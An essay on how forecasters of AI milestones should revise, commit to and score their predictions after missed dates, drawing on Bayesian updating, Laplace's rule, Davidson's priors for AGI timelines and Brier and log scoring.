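A forecast that always gives the same wait can deserve more suspicion than one whose wait grows. Ben can keep forecasting "20 years" only because he is certain of his 3.4% estimate. Someone less certain should expect a longer wait after each failure, unless enough progress has offset the failure.

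Moving a predicted date later is irrational when the original forecast doesn't explain the move and the forecaster has no new evidence. In 2020 Ann can't move her median to 2045 without admitting that she was wrong to rule out every year after 2040 in her first forecast. Cleo would be equally at fault if she still said "20 years" in 2020 without pointing to any progress.

Repeated misses are harder to excuse, especially confident ones. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of success within ten years on three successive occasions, the chance that all three forecasts miss is one in eight, even if her figures are right. If she says 90% each time, the chance is one in a thousand.

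### The letter in the desk

A forecaster can become more hopeful about next year while becoming less confident in her forecast as a whole. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) showed why the two are consistent in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. They asked students to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that he left it somewhere else. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds them empty.

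| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten. After the searcher has found seven drawers empty, three are left, and she can open only one of them. The chance that the letter is in the part of the desk she can search is now one third, and so is the chance that it is in the next drawer she opens.

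None of the 61 students who tried the original problem, or a matching one about waiting for a late bus, gave a correct set of three numbers. Only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises. In about two-thirds of their answers they held one figure fixed, often insisting that an 80% chance stays at 80% whatever the search finds. The locked drawers helped a lot. A third of a later group of 54 solved the desk problem, but none of them could then solve the bus problem. That is discouraging, since a forecaster's position is much more like waiting for a bus.

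Suppose a forecaster gives a machine an 80% chance of arriving within eight years, with each year equally likely. If seven years pass without it, she can say that its chance of arriving in the next year is higher than it was at the start of any earlier year. She should also say that the chance of her forecast coming true has fallen from 80% to one in three, because people who hear only the first statement will think she has learned nothing.

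The rising chance of finding the letter on the next look depends on not searching the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and may search one again. By their formula, after seven empty looks the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen only to 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next look has also fallen, from 10% to 7.6%. Engineers testing a known list of materials are somewhat like the orderly searcher. Researchers waiting for a new idea may be more like the professor, with less reason to expect success next year.

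### Choosing between theories after a miss

Most forecasters have a theory behind their date, and a miss should change how much they believe it. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories about a technology. If the optimistic theory is right, the technology has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030. If the cautious one is right, the chance is 10%. A miss therefore has a 30% chance under the optimistic theory and a 90% chance under the cautious one. If the technology hasn't arrived by 2030, the odds become three to one in favour of the cautious theory, and the forecaster's confidence in the optimistic theory should fall from 50% to 25%.

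The size of the drop depends on how much the theory had promised and on how strongly she believed it:

| Chance of success by 2030 if the optimistic theory is right | Confidence after a miss, starting from 50% | Confidence after a miss, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 70% | 25% | 75% |
| 95% | 5% | 33% |

Someone who was 90% sure of a theory that made success by 2030 almost certain should think the theory is probably wrong once that date is missed. If the theory gave only even odds of success by 2030, she can keep most of her confidence. Critics who treat every missed date as a refutation overlook this difference, as do enthusiasts who never treat one that way.

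She combines the theories to get a new date. Suppose she had expected a 20% chance of success in the 2030s under the optimistic theory and 10% under the cautious one. Averaged over both, she gave 40% to the years up to 2030 and 15% to the decade after. Removing the 40% leaves 60 points, so the 2030s now get 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. She would get the same answer by updating each theory separately and adding up the results, so the rule for years and the rule for theories are equivalent.

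By the time a predicted date passes, other evidence has usually arrived too. Suppose she had thought that, if the technology hadn't arrived by 2030, a working prototype would be 60% likely to exist by then under the optimistic theory and 10% likely under the cautious one. If somebody has built one, her odds on the optimistic theory rise sixfold. This more than makes up for the miss and leaves her 67% confident in that theory, higher than she started. A forecaster whose date for AGI passed in 2025 could fairly argue that AI results in mathematics since then are evidence of this kind.

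The argument works less well for someone who was very confident about the date. If the optimistic theory had made success 95% likely, the same prototype would bring her back only to 25%. The argument also requires her to lower her estimate if the prototype doesn't appear. In the original example, her estimate should have fallen further, from 25% to about 13%, if there had been no prototype by 2030. A forecaster who would not have lowered her estimate then can't count the prototype as evidence for the theory.

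### What does a long record of failure show?

Forecasters without a detailed theory can still draw some conclusions from the length of the wait alone. Notes to the online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter quote a simple model that Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published in 2012, in which AI has the same unknown probability of arriving each year. If that probability were 10%, the chance of 56 years passing without AI would have been only 0.3%. If it were 1%, the chance would have been 57%. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against the highest annual probabilities, but it hardly helps distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

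The best-known formula for this situation is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of succeeding, as though the record included one extra success and one extra failure.

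Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI, which it defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. If each year from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

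He rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Using months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade to 99%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, use two invented seismologists to show that the rule's result depends on the unit of time. Neither has seen an earthquake in ten years. Ada counts this as one quiet decade and gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron counts ten quiet years and gets 52%. As the unit shrinks, the result approaches 50%, which is exactly what their corrected formula gives. After T years without success, the formula puts the chance of none in the next t years at 1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

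This has the same shape as Cleo's forecast, and it makes the median further wait equal to the time already spent. Turchi quipped that a fusion reactor is always as many years away as the research programme is old, and the formula gives the same estimate for someone who knows nothing else about fusion. For AI, at the end of 2026, it gives a median of 2096. Hardly anyone who follows the field would accept a date that late, because they know other things about AI. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule can also give too early a date when people have been trying for only a short time and have good reason to expect a long wait.

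Davidson replaced the 50% chance for the first year with one based on how long comparable projects have taken. Among the 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts he listed, the median time to completion was 75 years. He considered such comparisons weak evidence, and settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In the simplest version of his method, a first-year chance of 1 in N becomes 1 in (N + n) after n years without success, and the median wait forecast at the start is N − 1 years.

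Failure lowers a probability estimate much less when the estimate starts low. After 64 failures, a starting estimate of 1 in 2 falls to 1 in 66, while one of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364. The six years since then bring the second estimate to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who in 2021 put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% needed a reason other than that failure, such as having expected from the outset that AGI would take centuries.

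He then allowed for the growth of the field by counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, instead of each year, as an attempt. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system gave 15%. He combined these estimates, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an overall chance of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

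*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this approach as a useful check on more detailed models, which may all share the same errors. But it reports central estimates ranging from the 2030s to the middle of this century. Those are hard to reconcile with Davidson's 20% probability by 2100, which implies a median after 2100.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. The method is still useful for showing that past failure alone does little to support either optimists or sceptics.

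### When should the counting start?

All these formulas need a date when people began trying. Davidson compared five, for two different first-year chances:

| Counting from | Chance of AGI by 2036, starting at 1 in 100 | Chance of AGI by 2036, starting at 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power like the brain's became affordable | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 8.9% | 4.2% |
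| 1945, the first digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650, when philosophers tried to put reasoning into symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC, when people were already trying to save themselves work | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The last row is right only if a year of effort in ancient Egypt was worth as much as a year at a modern laboratory. Davidson corrected for this by weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weights, the thousands of years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 attempts, and the chance by 2036 rises to between 4% and 5% for someone starting at 1 in 100.

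The start date matters less for people who expected a long wait anyway. It matters a great deal in Sevilla and Erdil's formula, which doesn't account for difficulty. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, moves the formula's median date for AGI from 2096 to 2040.

The later date is defensible because a new method can change the odds so much that older failures are weak evidence. But a forecaster who restarts the clock after every disappointment can discard the evidence against her each time. Under the test for honest reinterpretation, if she would have counted a success in 1990 as part of the same effort, she should also count the failures of those years.

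### Should a forecaster know which way she will move?

Ann, Ben and Cleo all knew in 2000 that their dates would move later if nothing arrived, so it may seem that they should have allowed for this in advance. This idea has a strict version for probabilities. A forecaster's probability for a fixed event today should equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If she expected tomorrow's figure to be higher on average, she would already have a reason to raise today's. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

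The rule applies to the average change, so the direction of the change can still be predictable. Suppose Ben gives a 50% chance of arrival by the start of 2020. There is a 3.4% chance that the technology will arrive within a year, which would raise his forecast to 100%, and a 96.6% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 48.2%. He is almost certain that his forecast will fall slightly, but the small chance of a large rise keeps the weighted average at 50%. A slip from 50% to 48% to 46% therefore doesn't show that he is slow to learn.

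The rule need not hold for medians. Suppose an engineer is 60% sure that a machine will be ready in 2030 and otherwise expects it in 2080. Her median is 2030. Tomorrow she will read a report that settles which date is right. There is a 60% chance that her median will stay at 2030 and a 40% chance that it will jump to 2080, so her median tomorrow will be 2050 on average. Her correct median today is still 2030, because the median doesn't depend on how late the later date is. Her mean date, by contrast, is 2050 both today and on average tomorrow.

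### Can a forecaster change her mind too much?

A rational forecaster can revise her forecast in either direction, but there is a limit to how much she should move it back and forth. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this limit into a test that can be applied without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

One way to measure how far a forecaster has moved is to square each change in her probability and add up the squares. Her uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), where p is her probability, so it is greatest at 50% (0.25) and zero at 0 or 100%. If she is rational, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so her total movement should on average equal the uncertainty she began with.

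For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

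Suppose a forecaster states each January how likely she thinks AGI is by the end of 2035, and her answers over five years are 20%, 50%, 25%, 60% and 30%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.0625, 0.1225 and 0.09, which add up to 0.365. Her uncertainty began at 0.16, so she should have expected total movement of no more than 0.16 through 2035. She has already moved more than twice that much, and at 30% she is less certain than when she started.

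One such series proves little, even though it looks bad. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.16 can reach 0.365 up to 44% of the time (0.16 ÷ 0.365), so she may just have lived through confusing years. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can show only that total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Reaching that level would take roughly nine swings between 25% and 75%. They recommend their main test only for sets of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which would typically take a dozen questions that started at even odds.

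With enough data, the test can detect excess movement. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, it showed about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. These forecasters changed their minds somewhat too much from week to week, unlike Tetlock's experts, who changed theirs too little after a surprise.

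A forecaster can pass the test while ignoring half the news or holding a consistent but mistaken picture of the world. The test also can't show from one series of forecasts that someone moved too little, because a probability that rises in tiny steps may be the right response to, for example, a politician getting through each day of a campaign without a blunder.

Uncertainty should fall on average, but it can rise in a particular year. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range might widen if the date moved later, because the probability would spread over more distant years.

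The test can't be used on a series of dates alone. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives the test a scale for measuring changes, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person whose range of possibilities was wide enough. To show that Kokotajlo's changing medians were irrational, a critic would need to know how widely he had spread his probability across possible dates each time.

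The dates can also make a change of mind look larger than it was. The first two medians that the AI Futures Project lists for him, 2070 and 2050, are twenty years apart, but the probabilities behind them differed by only ten percentage points, a movement of 0.01.

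## What should an AI forecaster commit to in advance?

Critics can't tell whether a forecaster revised her dates sensibly unless she wrote down her views at the start, and few of the people who predicted thinking machines or nanofactories did. A forecaster can avoid this problem by making some commitments on the day she publishes.

Suppose that a forecaster named Nora publishes a forecast of the Automated Coder milestone on 1 January 2027. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

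### Before publication

Nobody can directly observe what a company would prefer, so Nora has to say who will decide. To avoid grading her own forecast, she names three judges who don't work for AI companies or own shares in them. Each January they will look at staff surveys from the leading companies and vote on whether the milestone had arrived by the end of December. If a company refuses to allow a survey, they will decide from public evidence and publish their reasons.

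She also has to define "leading". The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a list of today's leading companies could miss a newcomer or an important Chinese laboratory. His group counts any laboratory that in the last two years has trained a model with at least 1% of the computing power of the largest training run up to then. This definition is broad, and it works only while somebody keeps good records of training runs. Nora adopts it and lets the judges choose the companies if the records stop.

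Even a well-defined question is no help if the forecaster misreports it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel what share of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist could expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that most of them wouldn't. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post announcing the panel, contained the same mistake. The institute corrected both the report and the post after readers complained.

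Nora gives the milestone a 40% chance of being reached by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, which leaves 20% for later or never. Her median is about the middle of 2028. Giving three dates shows how uncertain she is and makes it harder for anyone, including her, to treat a single year as the whole forecast.

Nora's figures assume that no government order or industry agreement stops the leading companies from training or using new models for more than three months in total. (The AI Futures Project's similar condition has no such limit.) A slowdown of that kind would void these figures, but she also publishes an unconditional figure that would still stand. She gives such a slowdown a 10% chance in 2027, and thinks the milestone would then have only a 10% chance of arriving that year, compared with 40% otherwise. Her unconditional figure for 2027 is therefore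 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 37%.

She then says which observations would change her mind, and by how much. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recommends something similar for scientific disputes. In its example, psychologists who disagree about general intelligence could have agreed, before seeing any data, on how far to adjust their confidence depending on whether a reasoning test predicted who forecasts well.

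If 2027 passes without an Automated Coder, Nora's chance for 2028 will be 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 33%. She expects a randomised trial in 2027 to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at a leading company. She thinks the trial has an 80% chance of finding at least a fourfold speed-up if the Automated Coder is coming in 2028, and a 60% chance if it is coming later or never. A speed-up that large would therefore raise her figure for 2028 from 33% to 40%, and a smaller one would cut it to 20%. Because she published these numbers in advance, she can't claim both results as evidence that she was right.

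Nora should publish a simple baseline too, because even experts can fail to beat one, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2022 tournament. Lifland has published his model's dates alongside his own, which lets readers compare them over time. In April 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030, partly because he suspected that the model had mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, the AI Futures Project reported. Three months later he expected an even more capable AI in 2027, which makes the model's date look better again.

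### While the forecast runs

Nora should keep every version of her forecast online with its date, and write down her reasons for each change. The AI Futures Project's history of its medians doesn't fully explain one change, because Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his median from 2050 to 2038.

A forecast can change because of new evidence, a new method, a new definition or a new condition, and Nora should report the effect of each separately. If she doesn't, readers may mistake an easier definition for progress in AI. The April 2026 update from the AI Futures Project comes close. It lists its reasons one by one but doesn't give the number of months each contributed.

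Nora can work this out by changing one thing at a time. She first runs her old method on the new data and records the result, then switches to the new method, and finally changes the definition or condition. The order could affect how much of the change she attributes to each step, so she should choose it before she starts.

### When the first date passes

At the end of 2027 the judges vote that no company has reached the milestone. Nora's 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.4², or 0.16, and she publishes the score before saying anything else. If the Automated Coder had arrived that year, she would have gotten a worse score of 0.6², or 0.36. She should report either result just as prominently.

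She may think the judges got it wrong. Perhaps a chief executive said in December that the company would rather keep its AI than its engineers, and she takes this as proof that the milestone had been reached. Once the official grade is public, she can argue for her reading, and she should work out what her scores would be under it. Her score for 2027 would worsen to 0.36, but she would score 0.16 and 0.04 for the two later dates.

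Her revision note could then be as short as this:

> As of 5 January 2028, I give the Automated Coder a 44% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 72% chance by the end of 2030, down from 60% and 80%. I had given it a 40% chance by the end of 2027. Because it didn't arrive (Brier score 0.16), I cut my 2028 forecast to 33%. I then raised it to 40% on new evidence from the uplift trial, and to 44% after adopting a new forecasting method. I haven't changed the definition or the condition.

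Her median for the Automated Coder has moved from about mid-2028 to about mid-2029. The note shows that this happened only because 2027 passed without one, and that what she learned in the meantime made her more hopeful. A newspaper could still truthfully report that she had pushed her forecast back by a year.

### How should the forecast be scored?

The Brier score suits Nora because she can't expect to improve it by lying. If she believes the chance is p but publishes q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't do anything about the first part, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 40% and says so, she expects a score of 0.24. If she says 70% to get attention, she expects 0.33, and if she says 0% to sound tough-minded, 0.40. (Lower is better.)

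Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that there are infinitely many such rules. The best-known alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and Nora's score for 2027 is the logarithm of 0.6, or −0.51.

The Brier and log scores differ most when someone is confident and wrong. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. The log score is therefore better for comparing people who all thought something very unlikely, as many did with AI's recent results in mathematics.

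A proper scoring rule stops encouraging honesty if the reward doesn't rise in proportion to the score. MacKay points out that when only first place wins a prize, someone in second or third place near the end has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. The leader has a reason to be dishonest too. When MacKay was ahead in his mathematics department's football tournament with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that his head of department couldn't overtake him. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) raises the same worry about an American government tournament that displayed the 20 best Brier scores on a leaderboard. A public league table of AI forecasters would probably have this problem too.

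It also takes many questions to separate skill from luck. Suppose two people forecast 100 tosses of a fair coin. One always gives heads a 50% chance and the other 60%. The second person is wrong, but gets the better Brier score about one time in seven. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) also questions whether doing well in a tournament is strong evidence of ability. But skill can show up over hundreds of questions. Tetlock and colleagues found that the top 2% of forecasters in one year of the government tournament did just as well the next year, which they wouldn't have done if they had only been lucky. Nora's three dates all concern one event, so her scores will be very weak evidence of her ability.

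Rare events make this worse. In one of Sempere's examples, the world has a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until a catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average, people who correctly say 2% will have a slightly worse record than people who say almost zero.

Nora should keep scoring her original forecasts after she revises them. If the Automated Coder arrives in October 2028, her first forecast of 60% will score 0.16 and her revised forecast of 44% will score a worse 0.31. If she graded only the latest version, nobody would notice that the revision had made her forecast worse.

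### What could go wrong with all this?

Precise criteria can miss what matters. By 2030 an AI company may have nobody with the title "software engineer", because the people who used to write code supervise AI agents instead. Nora's judges would then have to decide whether a company with no software engineers can meet the criterion of preferring to lose them. Sempere sees a similar difficulty with forecasts about automation in general, since portable music players never automated concert halls but changed how people listen to music.

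Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers. Nora could also ask whether the median engineer at a leading company would give up 90% of their colleagues to keep the AI, and whether a company has released a major product whose code no human wrote or checked. This takes more effort, and he admits that very similar questions can be dull to forecast. Some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many questions one asks.

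Public grading may also reward vagueness. Someone who says that AI "could transform programming within a few years" will never get a bad score, while critics can quote Nora's. Experts do worry about this. Tetlock and colleagues recall that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to the professionals in his first large study before they would take part. Graders could help by counting the claims too vague to grade and publishing that number next to the scores. A record of "3 graded, 12 too vague" would at least show readers how few of the claims the scores cover.

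Bets force people to be precise, but they favor the rich. A $20,000 stake, as in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, may be trivial to one forecaster and a year's savings to another, so we can infer little about confidence from its size unless we know what each can afford. The share of their savings they would risk would be more informative. Under a rule that MacKay describes, someone who is 60% sure of winning an even-money bet should stake 20% of the money they have set aside for betting.

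Ordinary bets also fail if the event would make money worthless. Someone who expects superintelligence to end scarcity or wipe out humanity gains nothing by winning. Instead, the sceptic can give the believer $100 now, and the believer pays back $200 in 2031 if the event hasn't happened. Ignoring interest, this is a fair bet for someone who gives the event a 50% chance. The sceptic has to trust the believer to pay, and the believer has to have the money. An ordinary bet is good enough for the Automated Coder, since people will presumably still want money soon after it arrives.

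Warnings are harder to judge because a successful one can prevent what it predicts. In the post where they predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues also called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier AI development. If companies take their advice, the milestone may not arrive, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. They could have forecast the probability of the milestone if nobody acts, but as Sempere notes, no one can settle that question once somebody has acted. The best a forecaster can do is predict events expected before a warning can take effect, such as next spring's results on a particular test. If a pause then stops the milestone, she should take neither credit nor blame for the date.

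A government slowdown raises much the same problem for a forecaster who never asked for one. Nora's conditional forecast would be void, but her unconditional forecast of 37% and her 10% forecast for the slowdown itself would still get scores. She can't call every delay a slowdown, because she fixed the limit at three months and left the decision to the judges. The Forecasting Research Institute also treats politics as something to forecast. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

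### How do existing practices compare?

No existing practice meets all of these commitments. Those marked "inference" in the table are based only on the failures of past forecasts. No research or established practice supports them in this form.

| Commitment | Basis | AI Futures Project's updates | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Metaculus | AI Forecast Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
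| Define the milestone | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only afterwards |
| Say who decides | Practice | No | Yes; for AGI, the panel | Yes | Yes, itself |
| Give probabilities for several dates | Research | Yes | Yes | On some questions | No |
| Forecast the condition too | Inference | No | Partly | On some questions | No |
| Name observations that would change the forecast | Research | Rarely | Partly | No | No |
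| Keep old versions public | Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, of its grades |
| Separate the causes of each change | Inference | Partly | No | No | No |
| Let an outsider grade the original wording | Inference | No | On some questions | Yes | Partly |
| Publish the grade before arguing for another reading | Inference | Partly | No | No | No |

The AI Futures Project explains its changes of mind better than the others do, but it grades its own forecasts. Metaculus, the forecasting site, fixes the question and the scoring rule in advance, but its forecasters don't have to say why they changed a forecast. According to Sempere, its scoring has also encouraged people to forecast many questions quickly instead of studying a few.

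The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is strong on definitions and dates. Besides a median, its experts gave dates by which they thought AGI was 25% likely (2039) and 75% likely (2065), assuming it arrives this century. The panel has also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its weakness is that the panel itself will decide whether AGI exists, so members are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

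Public ledgers let outsiders judge forecasts, but usually too late to fix the wording. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts. Each has a stated grading rule, archived evidence and a history of changes, and two AI models check the settled verdicts blind. By early September it had settled five forecasts and counted one as a hit. The site deliberately picks the "loudest" forecasts, so its 80% failure rate can't be generalized to all AI forecasts.

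The ledger's rule for scoring Hinton's forecast about radiologists dates from years after the deadline. The test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. This is a fair test of his advice to stop training them, but the forecast would have failed it even if software had read every scan better than a specialist, as long as hospitals had kept hiring radiologists.

Outside graders can also be too generous. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), whose assessments are partly AI-written, confirmed a forecast that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Its evidence was that the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in more than $270 billion. But much of that money pays for ordinary storage and software, and the site acknowledges that companies may not report AI revenue separately, so it should have left the forecast open.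 The site's hit rate also omits forecasts too vague to settle, so they don't count against a forecaster.

### Do such habits make forecasts more accurate?

Some related habits probably do improve accuracy, at least over short periods. Tetlock and colleagues describe a government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2013 and had more than 200 questions on world politics. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It had randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions to find out what helped. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. Better ways of combining people's forecasts added another 35%. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, the training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

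*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reported a later experiment in which some people received about half an hour of training while others read popular articles on forecasting. The trained group did better by 0.56 standard deviations, which would put its average member ahead of about 71% of the untrained group. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 trained newcomers in the government tournament with 199 untrained ones, and found that training changed how they reasoned but made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. The benefit is therefore less certain than the early results suggested, especially for beginners.

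None of these experiments tested the commitments that matter most for Nora, such as keeping old versions public or separating evidence from method. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the prospect of public failure makes people more careful, and they report little overconfidence among their forecasters. That is encouraging, but people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament may differ from people who write about AI. Muehlhauser also found that most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, a much shorter range than Nora's, so they can't show whether the same habits help with a date in 2030.

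Nora's commitments are useful mainly because they let other people check her work. If she also wants to be more accurate, she would probably gain most by averaging her forecasts with other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament beat the typical participant by about one standard deviation, though there was no evidence that even the median beat a formula that extended the trend.
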